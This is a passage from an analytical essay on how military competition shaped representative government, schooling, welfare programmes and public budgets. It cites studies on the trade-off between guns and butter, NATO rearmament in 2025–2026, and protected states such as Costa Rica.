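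Some of this advantage may come from choosing wars more carefully. Cox and Dincecco think that representative governments became more prudent about which wars they joined, and a government that avoids hopeless wars will win a larger share of the wars it fights, even if it fights no better. States also did not adopt budgets at random. Many European parliaments had long held the right to refuse taxes, and Cox and Dincecco doubt that the same reform would achieve as much where legislatures had no such right.

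Consent is also only one way to raise money for war. Federle, Rohner and Schularick find in *Who Wins Wars?* that windfalls from rising resource prices improve a country's chances of victory, largely by funding higher military spending.

War did not regularly push rulers toward parliaments either. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025), in *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation During Europe's Military Revolution*, find that war tended to produce reform where crown and parliament could each block the other. Some of these states became absolutist and others parliamentary. Where the king was already absolute, war did not lead to the same reforms. If military competition favoured parliamentary control of money, some rulers either did not see it or preferred to control a weaker state.

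From the late nineteenth century, several autocracies also introduced regular budgets, which reduced the military advantage of democracies. Outside checks on spending appear to have helped rulers raise money for war even without democracy.

### Madison's taxpayers and Weber's soldiers

Cox and Dincecco use their results to distinguish between two theories of why representative government might win wars. They take one from James Madison, a principal author of the American constitution, who called the power over the purse "the most complete and effectual weapon" that a constitution could give the people's representatives. In this theory, military power requires the consent of taxpayers and lenders, who are reluctant to fund a ruler whom nobody can check.

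The other theory comes from Weber, who wrote that "the basis of democratization is everywhere purely military in character". In this theory, the scarce resource is the effort of ordinary soldiers. A ruler who cannot watch every soldier must offer the troops a share of what they win. The right to vote makes that offer believable, much as Parliament's control of taxes made the promise to repay a loan believable.

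The evidence from the ten states supports Madison. Wider voting rights had no detectable effect on wartime spending or on victory. But wide voting rights came late in the period, so relatively few of the wars can have been fought under them. Weber could still be right that rulers granted the vote because they needed soldiers, even if the vote did not make the soldiers fight better. The history of conscription and the vote is better evidence on why rulers granted it.

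The two theories imply very different things about whose welfare war protected. If power depended on taxpayers and lenders, rulers had a military reason to protect property, keep courts independent and repay debts. The settlement that protected lenders' money also restricted jailing opponents without charge, as the Stuarts had done. But Madison's mechanism gave rulers no reason to feed or educate people who had no money to lend and no vote on taxes.

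British finance shows how narrow that protection could be. In the 1780s interest on the debt took somewhat more than half of tax revenue. The taxes fell largely on goods that ordinary people bought, and the interest went to people rich enough to own government bonds. Most ordinary people could not vote for the Parliament that had consented to the taxes on their behalf. Outside England the limits on government were weaker still. Brewer argues that the British state exported despotism to Ireland and India while allowing considerable liberty in England. Enslaved people grew much of the sugar and tobacco that Britain taxed.

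Under Weber's theory, far more people would have protection, because mass armies need the poor as well as the rich. In both theories, though, the protection lasts only while the ruler cannot get what these groups supply any other way. North and Weingast doubt that Parliament's supporters could have defeated Charles I in the 1640s if he had already had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

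## Citizens' welfare as an input to military strength

A government that relies on a mass army has a military reason to care whether the poor are healthy, can read and are willing to fight. Welfare is instrumental if it serves the state's power and surplus if it does not. One way to tell which kind a programme provides is to ask whether the state would be weaker if it cut the programme and gave the money to its armed forces instead.

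The military value of a welfare programme can change while the programme stays the same. Germany came out of the First World War with 1.5 million disabled ex-servicemen, half a million war widows and almost 2 million orphans, and the Weimar Republic spent as much as a fifth of its budget on veterans. During the war, the promise of a pension had military value because soldiers were probably less likely to desert if they trusted the state to support them or their widows. This applied even to pensions for men who would never fight again, such as a soldier blinded at Verdun in 1916. By the time the Republic was paying these pensions, the Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men, so it had little military use for the trust of future recruits. Most of the spending was now surplus to military needs, though veterans and their families were also a large bloc of voters.

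### How railways made ordinary people a military resource

Before railways, armies had to carry their supplies or take food from the land around them. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place, and an army of millions was impossible to feed. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured how much railways changed army size, using data on thirteen great powers in 443 country-years of war between 1600 and 2000.

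| Century | Average army of a great power at war | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew in every century, but until the twentieth they made up a roughly constant share of the population. In 1859 France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. From that year on, armies were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. Each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. No similar increase followed 1789, which counts against the common view that the French Revolution created the mass army by calling the whole nation to arms.

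After 1970, when guided missiles and other precision weapons let armies strike from a distance, the share of the population in uniform fell by 2 percentage points, roughly back to where it had been before railways. The evidence for this period is thinner, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and acquired nuclear weapons in the same era as cruise missiles. The world wars also account for most of the earlier rise, and leaving both out changes the results.

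Railways changed who served as well as how many. Earlier armies had filled their ranks with desperate men and, where the government could pay, foreigners. Several countries had conscription, but men with money could usually buy a substitute. Paying millions of soldiers a market wage would have been ruinous, so governments stopped letting men buy their way out. Austria made conscription universal in 1868, Russia in 1874, and France, which had tried it briefly in the 1790s, in 1905. An army that takes nearly every young man cannot be much healthier or better educated than the population it comes from.

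Military strength also depends on citizens' willingness to fight. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue, in a paper whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), that elites who needed mass armies began to provide public goods, took less for themselves and taught their populations to think of themselves as one nation. If so, military competition should have produced better health, more schooling and perhaps wider political rights, and there is documentary evidence on each.

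### Unfit recruits and school meals

During and after the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British army turned away so many volunteers that some officers thought the population was physically degenerating. Sir William Taylor, the head of the army's medical service, reported that 40 to 60 percent of the men who tried to enlist were unfit. In September 1903 the government appointed the Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration to investigate. The committee's *Fitzroy Report* (1904) set out what it learned from 68 witnesses.

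The committee found little support for the alarm. The Royal Colleges of Physicians and Surgeons replied that the army's figures showed no deterioration, and Taylor said he had never claimed they did. When jobs were plentiful, the army attracted mainly men who could not find or keep other work, and the former head of recruiting described many of them as "Rubbish". Of 90 Glasgow factory workers who applied to the army or navy, 85 got in. General Sir Frederick Maurice had warned that only two in five would-be soldiers were still in the ranks after two years. He based this on the known rejections and discharges, plus a guess at how many men recruiters had sent away without recording them.

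The anatomist D. J. Cunningham told the committee that the poor physique caused by poverty is not inherited, so better living conditions would repair it in one or two generations. On this view, a government could improve the health of recruits, and the place to start was with children. The committee's instructions originally concerned rejected recruits but were later widened to cover the health of the whole population, and its report discussed school feeding and medical inspection at length.

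In 1906 Parliament passed an Act allowing school meals, and in 1907 it passed one providing for medical inspection. By 1914 about 200,000 children were receiving free meals. The historian John Burnett attributes the committee's appointment to fears for national safety, but adds that teachers had been complaining that hungry children could not learn.

It is less clear why Parliament passed the Act. The recruiting figures had been public for several years under a Conservative government that did not pass such a law. In January 1906 an election gave the Liberals a large majority and brought 29 Labour members into Parliament, one of whom introduced the school meals bill. The Act allowed local authorities to feed children but did not require them to, so it seems poorly suited to preparing an army. Britain also had no conscription until 1916. The army's troubles probably made children's health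 a respectable national concern, and the election then produced a Parliament willing to spend money on it.

The US National School Lunch Act of 1946 declares it the policy of Congress, "as a measure of national security", to safeguard children's health and to encourage the consumption of American farm products. Supporters of the bill cited the wartime draft, which had rejected millions of men as unfit. But the federal government had been sending surplus food to schools since the 1930s to support farm prices. Agriculture committees handled the bill, and the Department of Agriculture ran the programme.

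Members of Congress from farm states therefore had a reason to vote for school lunches even if every recruit had been healthy. The programme's design also fits the farm motive better than the military one. Planners who mainly wanted stronger soldiers would have concentrated on undernourished children. The Act instead let local schools decide which children were too poor to pay.

### Schools after a defeat

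Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806 is the classic example of a military disaster that led to educational reform. Reformers founded the University of Berlin in 1810 and adopted a form of universal conscription in 1813, although men from better-off families could still often avoid service. But Prussia had already made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, so Jena can explain why the government later improved its schools but not why it wanted peasants to attend them.

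France after 1870 fits the military explanation better. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2014) describes the case in detail. In the 1860s about a fifth of French citizens spoke only a local dialect. The education minister, Victor Duruy, proposed sweeping reforms, but Napoleon III let the legislature defeat them. In September 1870 the Prussians captured the emperor at Sedan, and Germany later took Alsace and Lorraine. Many educated French people blamed the defeat on Prussia's better schools.

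Under Jules Ferry, who became education minister in 1879, France made public primary schools free in 1881 and schooling compulsory from age six to thirteen in 1882. The government built 17,320 new schools, where children learned that their first duty was to defend the fatherland. Enrolment rose by about a fifth, from 1,176 pupils per 10,000 inhabitants in 1870 to 1,430 in 1912. These figures understate the change, because many of the children on the earlier registers had never attended.

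France made schooling free in 1881, eleven years after its defeat at Sedan. The defeat had removed the emperor and given republican reformers a patriotic argument, but they still had to win elections, and they did not control both houses of parliament and the presidency until 1879. They also had their own reasons for wanting to take education away from the Catholic Church.

In Japan, fear of foreign military power seems to have mattered more, and voters hardly at all. American warships forced the country to open to trade in the 1850s, and the leaders who took power in 1868 concluded that mass schooling was one source of Western strength. In 1872 they made four years of school compulsory. They knew literate subjects might be harder to rule but thought ignorant ones more dangerous. Crowds angry about the cost destroyed at least 2,000 schools, but enrolment still rose from 28 percent of school-age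 children in 1873 to 98 percent in 1910. The schools made the state stronger and eventually gave most Japanese an education, though many parents in the 1870s did not see them as a benefit.

### How much schooling rivalry explains

To see whether these cases reflect a general pattern, Aghion and colleagues assembled data, with many gaps, on primary enrolment in 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. They counted a country as having a military rival if its leaders and another country's regarded each other as enemies, competitors and potential military threats. They compared each country with itself over time, allowing for worldwide trends. Having a rival was associated with 55 more pupils per 10,000 inhabitants, about 5 percent of the average enrolment. Having fought a war in the previous ten years was associated with about 100 more.

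A nationalist government might both build schools and provoke its neighbours, in which case the rivalry would not have caused the schooling. So the researchers also looked at rivalries between a country's neighbours and third countries, which the country itself is less likely to have started. These rivalries were associated with 110 more pupils per 10,000 inhabitants, but they raised a country's chance of having a rival of its own by only about 13 percentage points. If they affected schooling only by raising that chance, having a rival would have to add about 840 pupils per 10,000 inhabitants (110 divided by 0.131), or four fifths of the average enrolment. An effect that large is hard to believe, so nearby rivalries probably affect schooling in other ways too.

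The results also call for caution because a country's enrolment changes slowly, so its figures for 1950 and 1951 are hardly separate pieces of evidence. Most of the results lost statistical significance in tests that allowed for this. The published version, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019), describes education as "associated with" military threats and does not call this a causal effect.

The effect of rivalry also depended on the type of government. On a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), the estimates imply that a rivalry adds about 94 pupils per 10,000 inhabitants at the midpoint and 317 at the democratic end, but reduces enrolment by about 129 at the autocratic end. The figures for the two ends assume that the effect changes steadily along the scale, which may not be true. The researchers argue that people who get little from their country have little reason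 to fight hard for it, so an autocrat gains less military strength by educating them. If this is right, military competition expanded schooling most among people who already had some protection against their rulers.

For a country in the middle of the political scale, military rivalry was associated with more schooling only once industry made up about a fifth of the economy. Armies had valued discipline and patriotism for centuries without sending peasants to school, so the change probably came from modern weapons, which required soldiers with basic skills. Countries with higher school enrolment were also more likely to win their next war, but countries with higher military spending were not.

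### Schools against rebellion

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that governments often built schools because they feared their own people. Frederick II of Prussia approved plans for rural schooling in 1754, before the Seven Years War began, and peasants rebelled in the 1740s and 1750s. He wanted village children to learn enough religion and morals that they would not steal or murder, but not so much that they would leave for the towns. His advisers proposed a separate rural curriculum that would be useless for getting a city job, according to passages in Econlib's *Obedience School*.

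Paglayan compared primary school enrolment in 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. The data captured civil wars in 23 of them. In countries where the war took place under a non-democratic government, about 20 percent of children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school before it. Twenty years later, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than the trend in countries without a civil war would predict. After Chile's civil war in 1859, the government concentrated new schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan's later book extends the data to 42 countries, according to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025).

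The effect of civil war is larger than that of foreign rivalry. Children aged 5 to 14 make up perhaps a fifth to a quarter of a population with high birth rates, so 55 more pupils per 10,000 inhabitants raises the share of those children at school by 2 to 3 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since the studies cover different countries and periods, and a civil war is a greater shock than a rivalry. Paglayan also acknowledges that other changes may have followed civil wars, and that enrolment depends on what parents want as well as on what governments supply.

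The two explanations are compatible, since a government could want both obedient soldiers and peasants who would not revolt. But they imply different things about what citizens received from schooling. An army that needs men who can read maps and maintain machinery has to teach them useful skills. A government that fears rebellion has a reason to teach obedience and withhold skills that would help people advance. Both kinds of schooling serve the state's power, but the second may not count as welfare.

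Neither explanation works everywhere. Almost all white men in the United States could already vote when the American movement for public schools began in the 1830s. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that the Civil War did not lead to the centralised school-building that followed civil wars elsewhere. Newly enfranchised Black citizens pressed for the school systems that Southern states set up after the war. Industry's demand for skilled workers explains school expansion well in the Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asia in the 1950s, but poorly in the nineteenth century, when industrial England had fewer children in school than much of Europe. Elections cannot explain most of the early growth either, because most children in Europe and Latin America were already enrolled before their countries became democracies.

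### Conscription and the vote

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski extended the military argument from schools to political rights. Cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, and rulers who needed millions of conscripts had to give them a say in government. According to Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption*, Andreski thought this pressure weakened once tanks and aircraft made mass armies obsolete. This puts the change too early, since the armies of the Second World War had thousands of tanks and aircraft and were among the largest ever raised.

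Britain is the best case for the theory. It introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men as young as 19 if they had served in the war. The same law took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years. But it also gave the vote to many women over 30, who were not subject to conscription.

In other countries, conscription and voting rights often arrived decades apart. France gave all men the vote in 1848, more than half a century before it made conscription universal. Prussia began conscripting men in 1813, but until 1918 it kept an electoral system that gave more weight to the votes of men who paid more tax. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a lost war and a revolution. In both world wars, the United States drafted Black men from Southern states that prevented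 most of them from voting. Governments evidently could conscript people for decades without giving them political rights.

The vote may still have made conscription easier. In the great-power data of Onorato and colleagues, democracies at war put an additional 1.3 percent of their population in uniform, a large difference when the average was between 1.6 and 3.4 percent. This is consistent with Cox and Dincecco's finding that wider voting rights did not help states win wars, since a larger army can still lose. Rulers who wanted mass armies therefore seem to have gained something from sharing power, even if many preferred compulsion.

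### How much of the welfare state comes from war

War can expand the welfare state without any government treating its citizens as a military resource. *Warfare and Welfare* (Obinger, Petersen and Starke, 2018) distinguishes preparation for war, mobilisation during it, and the years that follow. Governments need fit and willing people mainly in the first two periods. According to ScienceNordic, Japan's army, for example, lobbied for the Ministry of Health and Welfare that the government created in 1938, during the war with China, and a national health insurance scheme soon followed. Japan had no labour movement strong enough to demand either.

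Much of the growth in welfare came after the wars, when armies were shrinking. Obinger, Schmitt and Seelkopf (2022), in *Mass Warfare and the Development of the Modern Welfare State*, find that Western countries introduced or reformed unemployment benefits in a cluster after the First World War and family allowances in a cluster after the Second. Demobilised soldiers needed work, the bombed and bereaved needed help, and wartime taxes remained in place to pay for it. In 1950, support for war victims ranged from zero to over 30 percent of social spending across 18 Western countries, with the highest shares in belligerents that had small welfare states, such as the United States and Japan. A good deal of this was surplus welfare, since cutting it would not have weakened the armed forces.

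Among the same 18 countries, those that had suffered more in the Second World War spent a larger share of national income on social programmes after it, even allowing for their wealth, the age of their population and the strength of left-wing parties. Suffering was measured by things like the length of a country's involvement, fighting on its own territory and casualties. The gap in spending was statistically significant until the late 1960s and had practically vanished by 1980. Average spending across the 18 countries was 8.5 percent of national income in the early 1950s and kept rising as the gap closed. The countries that the war had affected only lightly must therefore have caught up, which means something other than war was enough to build a large welfare state.

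Labour movements and elections are the most likely alternatives to military competition as explanations for the growth of state welfare. Germany introduced health insurance, accident insurance and old-age pensions in the 1880s, when it was at peace in Europe, largely because Chancellor Otto von Bismarck wanted to draw workers away from the socialists. *Mass Warfare and the Welfare State* (Obinger and Petersen, 2017) describes the influence of war as contested. That influence is hard to separate from the influence of unions and left-wing parties, because both world wars strengthened them.

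Social spending kept growing after 1970 even as mass armies shrank, which suggests that military need was not the main support of the welfare state. Military need does help to explain why governments took up primary schooling, children's health and support for soldiers' families when they did, and it probably brought some of these programmes forward by years or decades. It explains much less of current social spending, because the largest social expense in most rich countries is pensions for people too old to fight.

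## Guns versus butter: whether military spending displaces social spending

A pension for someone too old to fight uses money that the government could have spent on a missile. Every pension has an opportunity cost, which is the best alternative the government gives up to pay for it. In this sense the argument's third premise, that surplus welfare reduces the resources available for power, is true almost by definition.

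Crowding out is the stronger claim that a rise in one kind of spending causes a fall in another. A government can buy a missile without cutting pensions if it raises taxes or borrows. *Buy Guns or Buy Roses?* (García-Serrador, Sarasa-Flores and Ulloa, 2025) describes the choice between arms and welfare as zero-sum once a government has run out of room in its budget. How often governments are in that position is an empirical question.

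### Four ways to pay for arms

A hypothetical country has an output of 100, government revenue of 40 and a balanced budget. It spends 2 on defence, 25 on social programmes and 13 on everything else. It then decides to raise defence spending to 5 percent of output.

| | Before | Cut social spending | Raise taxes | Borrow | Wait for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 108.6 |
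| Revenue | 40 | 40 | 43 | 40 | 43.4 |
| Defence | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Social spending | 25 | 22 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Other spending | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Deficit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the government pays for the extra military spending entirely by cutting social spending, social spending falls by 12 percent. Raising taxes instead leaves households and firms with 57 rather than 60.

If the government borrows 3 every year at 3 percent interest, and borrows to pay the interest too, nobody pays anything in the first year, but the debt reaches about 34 after ten years. Interest then comes to about 1 a year, and the government still has to fund the original 3 each year. Borrowing therefore suits a short emergency better than a permanent increase in military spending.

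Growth can fund higher military spending only if the government freezes all its other spending until output has risen by 8.6 percent, which takes between five and six years at 1.5 percent a year. Spending on pensions doesn't rise during that time, so if the number of pensioners grows each year, each one gets less.

Arms spending can also produce some growth. Ilzetzki (2025) reports in *Guns and Growth* that economists broadly agree the economy expands to accommodate at least part of a military build-up. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) puts the average effect at close to one for one, so an extra 3 on defence adds about 3 to output. In the invented country, for as long as the effect lasts, the extra output would bring in about 1.2 in taxes, enough to pay for 40 percent of the increase. Countries that import their weapons gain less, because much of the money goes to foreign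 factories.

To separate cause from effect, the IMF's economists needed build-ups unrelated to the state of the economy. In *Defense Spending*, Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5 to sort 116 peacetime build-ups by cause and checked its answers by hand. Foreign threats or alliance decisions caused 59 of them, and the effect in those cases was also about one for one.

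### How governments paid in the past

In *Guns and butter*, a study from Germany's Kiel Institute, Marzian and Trebesch (2025) collected the budgets of 20 countries from 1870 to 2022 and identified 114 military booms. They found little evidence that governments cut social spending to pay for them. Governments financed wartime booms mainly with debt, and peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes.

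*How to Finance Europe’s Military Buildup?* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025), an earlier analysis of nearly the same data, found that a typical build-up outside the world wars lasted five years and raised military spending by about 1.5 percent of GDP. Non-military spending grew during these build-ups. But the figures by type of spending cover only central government, so they would miss cuts by local authorities that ran schools or clinics.

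Taxpayers seem to have borne much of the cost. More than a decade after a build-up began, tax revenue was still 20 to 30 percent above its original level and top tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher, according to the Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025). Governments rarely repealed a new tax completely. Peacock and Wiseman described the same ratchet in British public finance.

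The IMF's economists looked at more countries over a shorter period. They found 215 booms in 164 countries since 1946, defining a boom as a rise in defence spending of at least 1 percent of GDP (averaged over two years). The typical boom added 2.7 percent of GDP in about two and a half years, and deficits financed roughly two thirds of the increase. On average, social spending did not fall.

In 26 percent of the booms, however, governments paid for the increase mainly by cutting other spending. Within three years, these governments had reduced social spending by about 1 percent of GDP, including cuts to health, education and social protection. This result is partly circular, because the researchers selected these cases for their cuts to other spending, but it still shows that the cuts extended to social programmes, and by how much.

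*How governments finance and defund military spending* (Bolouri, Lohse and Qari, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of the trade-off. It uses data from 167 countries, mostly since the Second World War, to work out where each additional euro of military spending came from.

| | Borrowing | Taxes | Civilian cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Low-debt countries | 75% | 11% | 14% |
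| High-debt countries | 41% | 33% | 26% |

(The high-debt borrowing figure is what remains after subtracting the other two.) In the invented country, the average pattern would cut civilian spending of 38 by 0.54, or 1.4 percent. Larger build-ups brought deeper cuts, so the cut for an increase from 2 to 5 may be larger.

When the military share fell by 10 percentage points, the civilian share rose by 5, but it fell by less than 2 when the military share rose by the same amount. A country that armed and then disarmed would therefore usually end up with more civilian spending than it started with.

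Poorer countries have less access to credit and collect less tax, so one would expect military spending to crowd out more social spending there. *Military Spending and Crowding-Out Effects* (David, Miningou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 33 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2023. Two of its three methods found no clear effect. The third used instrumental variables to isolate changes in military spending that happened for reasons unrelated to the rest of the budget. By this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in the military's share of the budget lowered the shares of education and health by about 1 percentage point over several years.

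Military spending displaced health budgets sooner than education budgets, probably because governments can postpone buying medicines more easily than they can stop paying teachers. It displaced health spending where foreign aid was scarce, but not where aid was fairly plentiful.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. If the invented country borrows 3 for defence, social spending stays at 25, but its share of the budget drops from 62.5 to 58.1 percent. Researchers who measure budget shares would count this as crowding out, but those who measure the amount spent would not. David and colleagues use shares, so their result doesn't necessarily mean that any clinic lost funding.

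Reverse causation can hide a real trade-off. Governments tend to raise defence spending after growth and revenue have been strong. An oil exporter with a windfall may buy fighter jets and build hospitals in the same year, so both kinds of spending rise together even if the government would have built more hospitals without the jets. War distorts the comparison in the other direction, because fighting damages the tax base and forces cuts to social spending that would have come even if the army had cost nothing extra.

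The length of a study also affects its results, and one that stops after two years will mostly show borrowing. In the IMF's data, cuts to other spending played little part at first and became important only in later years. On average, temporary booms were financed entirely by deficits for their first three years, while higher revenue paid for about half of the permanent ones.

Social spending grew almost everywhere in the twentieth century, so military spending could also displace it without causing cuts, for example if a pension budget grew by 2 percent a year instead of 3. Marzian and Trebesch partly account for this by comparing years of military build-up with other years.

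After military spending booms connected with fighting on a country's own territory, public debt rose by about 14 percent of GDP and social spending fell in real terms, however the government paid for its arms. Peacetime booms had no such effect on average. About half of the IMF's booms were wartime booms by this definition, and nearly nine tenths took place in emerging and developing economies, whereas the Kiel data cover mainly richer countries. These differences help reconcile the two sets of results.

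### Guns and butter together, and the Soviet exception

West Germany built a new army between 1955 and 1963 and bought hundreds of Starfighter jets without cutting its welfare state. Tax revenue was growing quickly, and the government could use money it had previously spent on hosting allied troops. The United States began a large build-up in 1965, the same year Congress created public health insurance for the old and the poor. Congress did not raise income taxes to pay for the Vietnam War until 1968, when it also demanded cuts in other spending.

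Britain and Germany in the 1930s are a more important test, because they were about to fight each other. Nazi Germany paid for much of its build-up off the books, by giving arms makers bills that they could exchange for cash at the central bank. Britain froze its non-military spending in the middle of the decade but did not cut it, which is a mild form of crowding out. Marzian and Trebesch argue that Britain armed too slowly because the Treasury insisted on a balanced budget. Public debt was above 150 percent of GDP, largely because of the First World War. If they are right, the cost of that war held back British rearmament more than welfare spending did.

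The Soviet Union carried a far heavier burden, because it was competing with a much richer state. A country with half its rival's output must spend 12 percent of that output on arms to match a rival that spends 6 percent. By the 1980s, the CIA estimated that the Soviet military took 15 to 17 percent of output. Any such figure is uncertain, since planners set Soviet prices and the published defence budget left out most of the cost. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev said the true budget was 77 billion roubles, nearly four times the previously published figure.

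Soviet citizens had free schooling, free health care and pensions, but military spending left less for consumer goods, housing and hospitals. Male life expectancy fell by about four years between the mid-1960s and 1980, although heavy drinking was a major cause.

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the world's military spending nearly halved as a share of GDP, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Military Spending in IMF Fiscal Policy Advice*. Central planning, nationalism and low oil prices all contributed to the collapse, so it does not prove that arms spending destroys states. But the Soviet Union had put a larger share of its output into arms than the United States, which survived and had a large welfare state.

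### Rearmament in 2025 and 2026

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise defence spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035 (NATO 2026). The target, which replaced a 2014 goal of 2 percent, consists of 3.5 percent for core defence and 1.5 percent for broader security, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). The broader part includes cyber security and roads that can carry heavy military vehicles, some of which governments would have paid for anyway.

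Core defense spending by Canada and NATO's European members rose from 1.40 percent of GDP in 2014 to 1.99 percent in 2024, and NATO expected it to reach 2.27 percent in 2025 (Euronews 2025). In real terms, it rose by 20 percent in 2025 alone, to $574 billion, according to NATO figures (Airforce Technology 2026). Poland, Lithuania and Latvia already spent more than 3.5 percent of GDP that year, while Spain, Canada and Belgium spent 2 percent (Middle East Online, *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada's defence spending*). Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver (2026) calculate that meeting the full target would take an increase about as large as the typical military spending boom since 1946.

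Governments have so far paid for military spending in different ways. Germany loosened the constitutional limit on its borrowing, and the European Union relaxed its deficit rules and offered €150 billion in defence loans, according to the Center for Global Development, an American research institute. Lithuania raised its corporate tax and excise duties, according to the Kiel Institute's *Munich Security Conference 2025* (2025).

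Britain has relied more on cuts. It reduced foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income to help pay for defence. Its current plan gives the Ministry of Defence £298 billion over four years, £15 billion more than the government had set aside in 2025. In *The Raid*, a critical analysis for the Transition Security Project, Cashman (2026) finds that £9.8 billion of that increase comes from other departments. The largest cuts fall on investment, especially in energy and transport.

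That is nearly two thirds of the latest increase, a far higher proportion than the historical average, but the amount is small, roughly a tenth of 1 percent of GDP a year. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a path to defence spending of 3 percent of GDP by 2030 and ruled out crude cuts to welfare, according to *Budget to set path to 3 per cent defence spend by 2030* (Jones, 2026).

Voters give governments good reason to avoid such cuts. CFR's *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom* cites 2025 polls in which 49 percent of British respondents wanted higher defence spending, but 57 percent opposed raising taxes for it and 53 percent opposed cutting other spending. In France, 66 percent preferred larger deficits. Foreign aid is easier to cut because its recipients cannot vote in British elections. If David and colleagues are right that aid protects African health budgets from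 military spending, cutting aid to fund European rearmament may reduce health spending in Africa.

### How much power a welfare cut buys

Historically, then, governments took about 18 cents of each extra euro for arms from civilian budgets. At that rate, if Europe and Canada raised core defence spending from 2.27 to 3.5 percent of GDP, civilian programmes would lose about 0.2 percent of GDP. Even at the high-debt rate of 26 cents, they would lose about 0.3 percent. By comparison, social spending in rich countries is around a fifth of GDP.

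Such a cut also adds little to a state's power. In the IMF's data, a typical boom raised real military spending by about 60 percent within three years, but raised an index of national power by only 7 percent, because the index also counts population, industry and energy use. If 18 percent of the money came from civilian cuts, those cuts raised the index by a little over 1 percent. The index is crude, but rival states usually differ in size by far more than 1 percent. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro 2025) likewise finds that even sharp increases in military spending deter war only modestly.

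These figures show how rearmament affects welfare spending, but the third premise is about the reverse effect. A state with high taxes and heavy debt can raise less extra money in an emergency, and generous pensions may be why its taxes and debt are high. The larger cuts in high-debt countries are consistent with this concern. So is the asymmetry that Bolouri and colleagues found, in which civilian programmes grow in peacetime and lose only part of that gain when the country rearms.

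The third premise is therefore weak for a peacetime increase of a few percent of GDP, which governments can mostly cover with debt and taxes. It is even weaker where the programmes at risk of cuts also produce healthier or better-trained recruits, or where an ally's protection lowers what a state needs to spend. It is stronger in a major war, in a poor country with little aid, or in a rivalry that lasts for decades and uses up a government's ability to tax and borrow. The invented country would have to find another 13 percent of output each year, equal to half of its social spending, to reach the Soviet level of military spending, 15 percent of output.

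Surplus welfare could also weaken a state slowly, by displacing investment instead of arms. If a state's economy grows half a percentage point faster than its rival's for fifty years, its relative size increases by about 28 percent, which matters much more than a 1 percent gain in an index of power. Studies of military budgets do not measure whether welfare slows growth, and the answer probably depends on whether the money would otherwise go to productive investment, such as factories, or to luxuries, such as palaces.

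## Welfare-oriented states that survived under protection

A government can spend on pensions instead of missiles and still be secure if an ally or patron defends it. Neutrality can have a similar effect if rivals respect it, and so can a location between two rivals that each want to keep the other out.

| Arrangement | Example | Who has to keep up with rival powers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal alliance | Denmark and Norway in NATO | Mainly the strongest ally |
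| Informal patronage | Ireland, outside NATO but next to Britain | The patron, which has promised nothing |
| Respected neutrality | Switzerland | Largely the neutral state itself |
| Buffer position | Austria between the Cold War blocs | The two rivals, which hold each other off |

None of these arrangements takes a state out of military competition completely. An ally or patron bears most of the pressure, but the protected state's survival then depends more on the protector's strength and goodwill than on its own military spending. South Vietnam fell two years after American troops left, and East Germany disappeared within a year of the Soviet Union's decision not to prop up its government. Neutral states get less relief because they usually have to deter invasion themselves, and buffer states have historically been the most likely to lose their independence.

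The fourth premise, that power-seeking states prevail, can therefore be true among great powers even though dozens of states under their protection spend their money on things other than military power.

### Costa Rica without an army

José Figueres won a short civil war in Costa Rica in 1948 and abolished the army that December, partly for practical reasons. Abarca and Ramírez-Varas (2025), in *A Farewell to Arms*, explain that he had wanted to rebuild the armed forces, but the United States was reluctant to let him buy weapons. He had won with the help of the Caribbean Legion, a group that planned to overthrow the dictators of Nicaragua, Honduras and the Dominican Republic, and Washington wanted him to end the Legion's campaign.

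Within weeks, Costa Rican exiles invaded from Nicaragua with the support of its dictator, Anastasio Somoza. The government invoked the Rio Treaty, a mutual defence pact between the United States and Latin American countries, and repelled the attack. It did the same when a second force came from Nicaragua in 1955, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each.

To estimate what these changes did for the economy, Abarca and Ramírez-Varas built a "synthetic" Costa Rica, a weighted average of Latin American countries that together resembled the real one before 1949. Between 1950 and 2010, income per head grew 2.28 percent a year in the real Costa Rica and 1.46 percent in the synthetic one. Over sixty years, that difference makes income per head about 60 percent higher. With other versions of the method, the estimated gain ranged from 0.51 to 0.89 percentage points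 a year.

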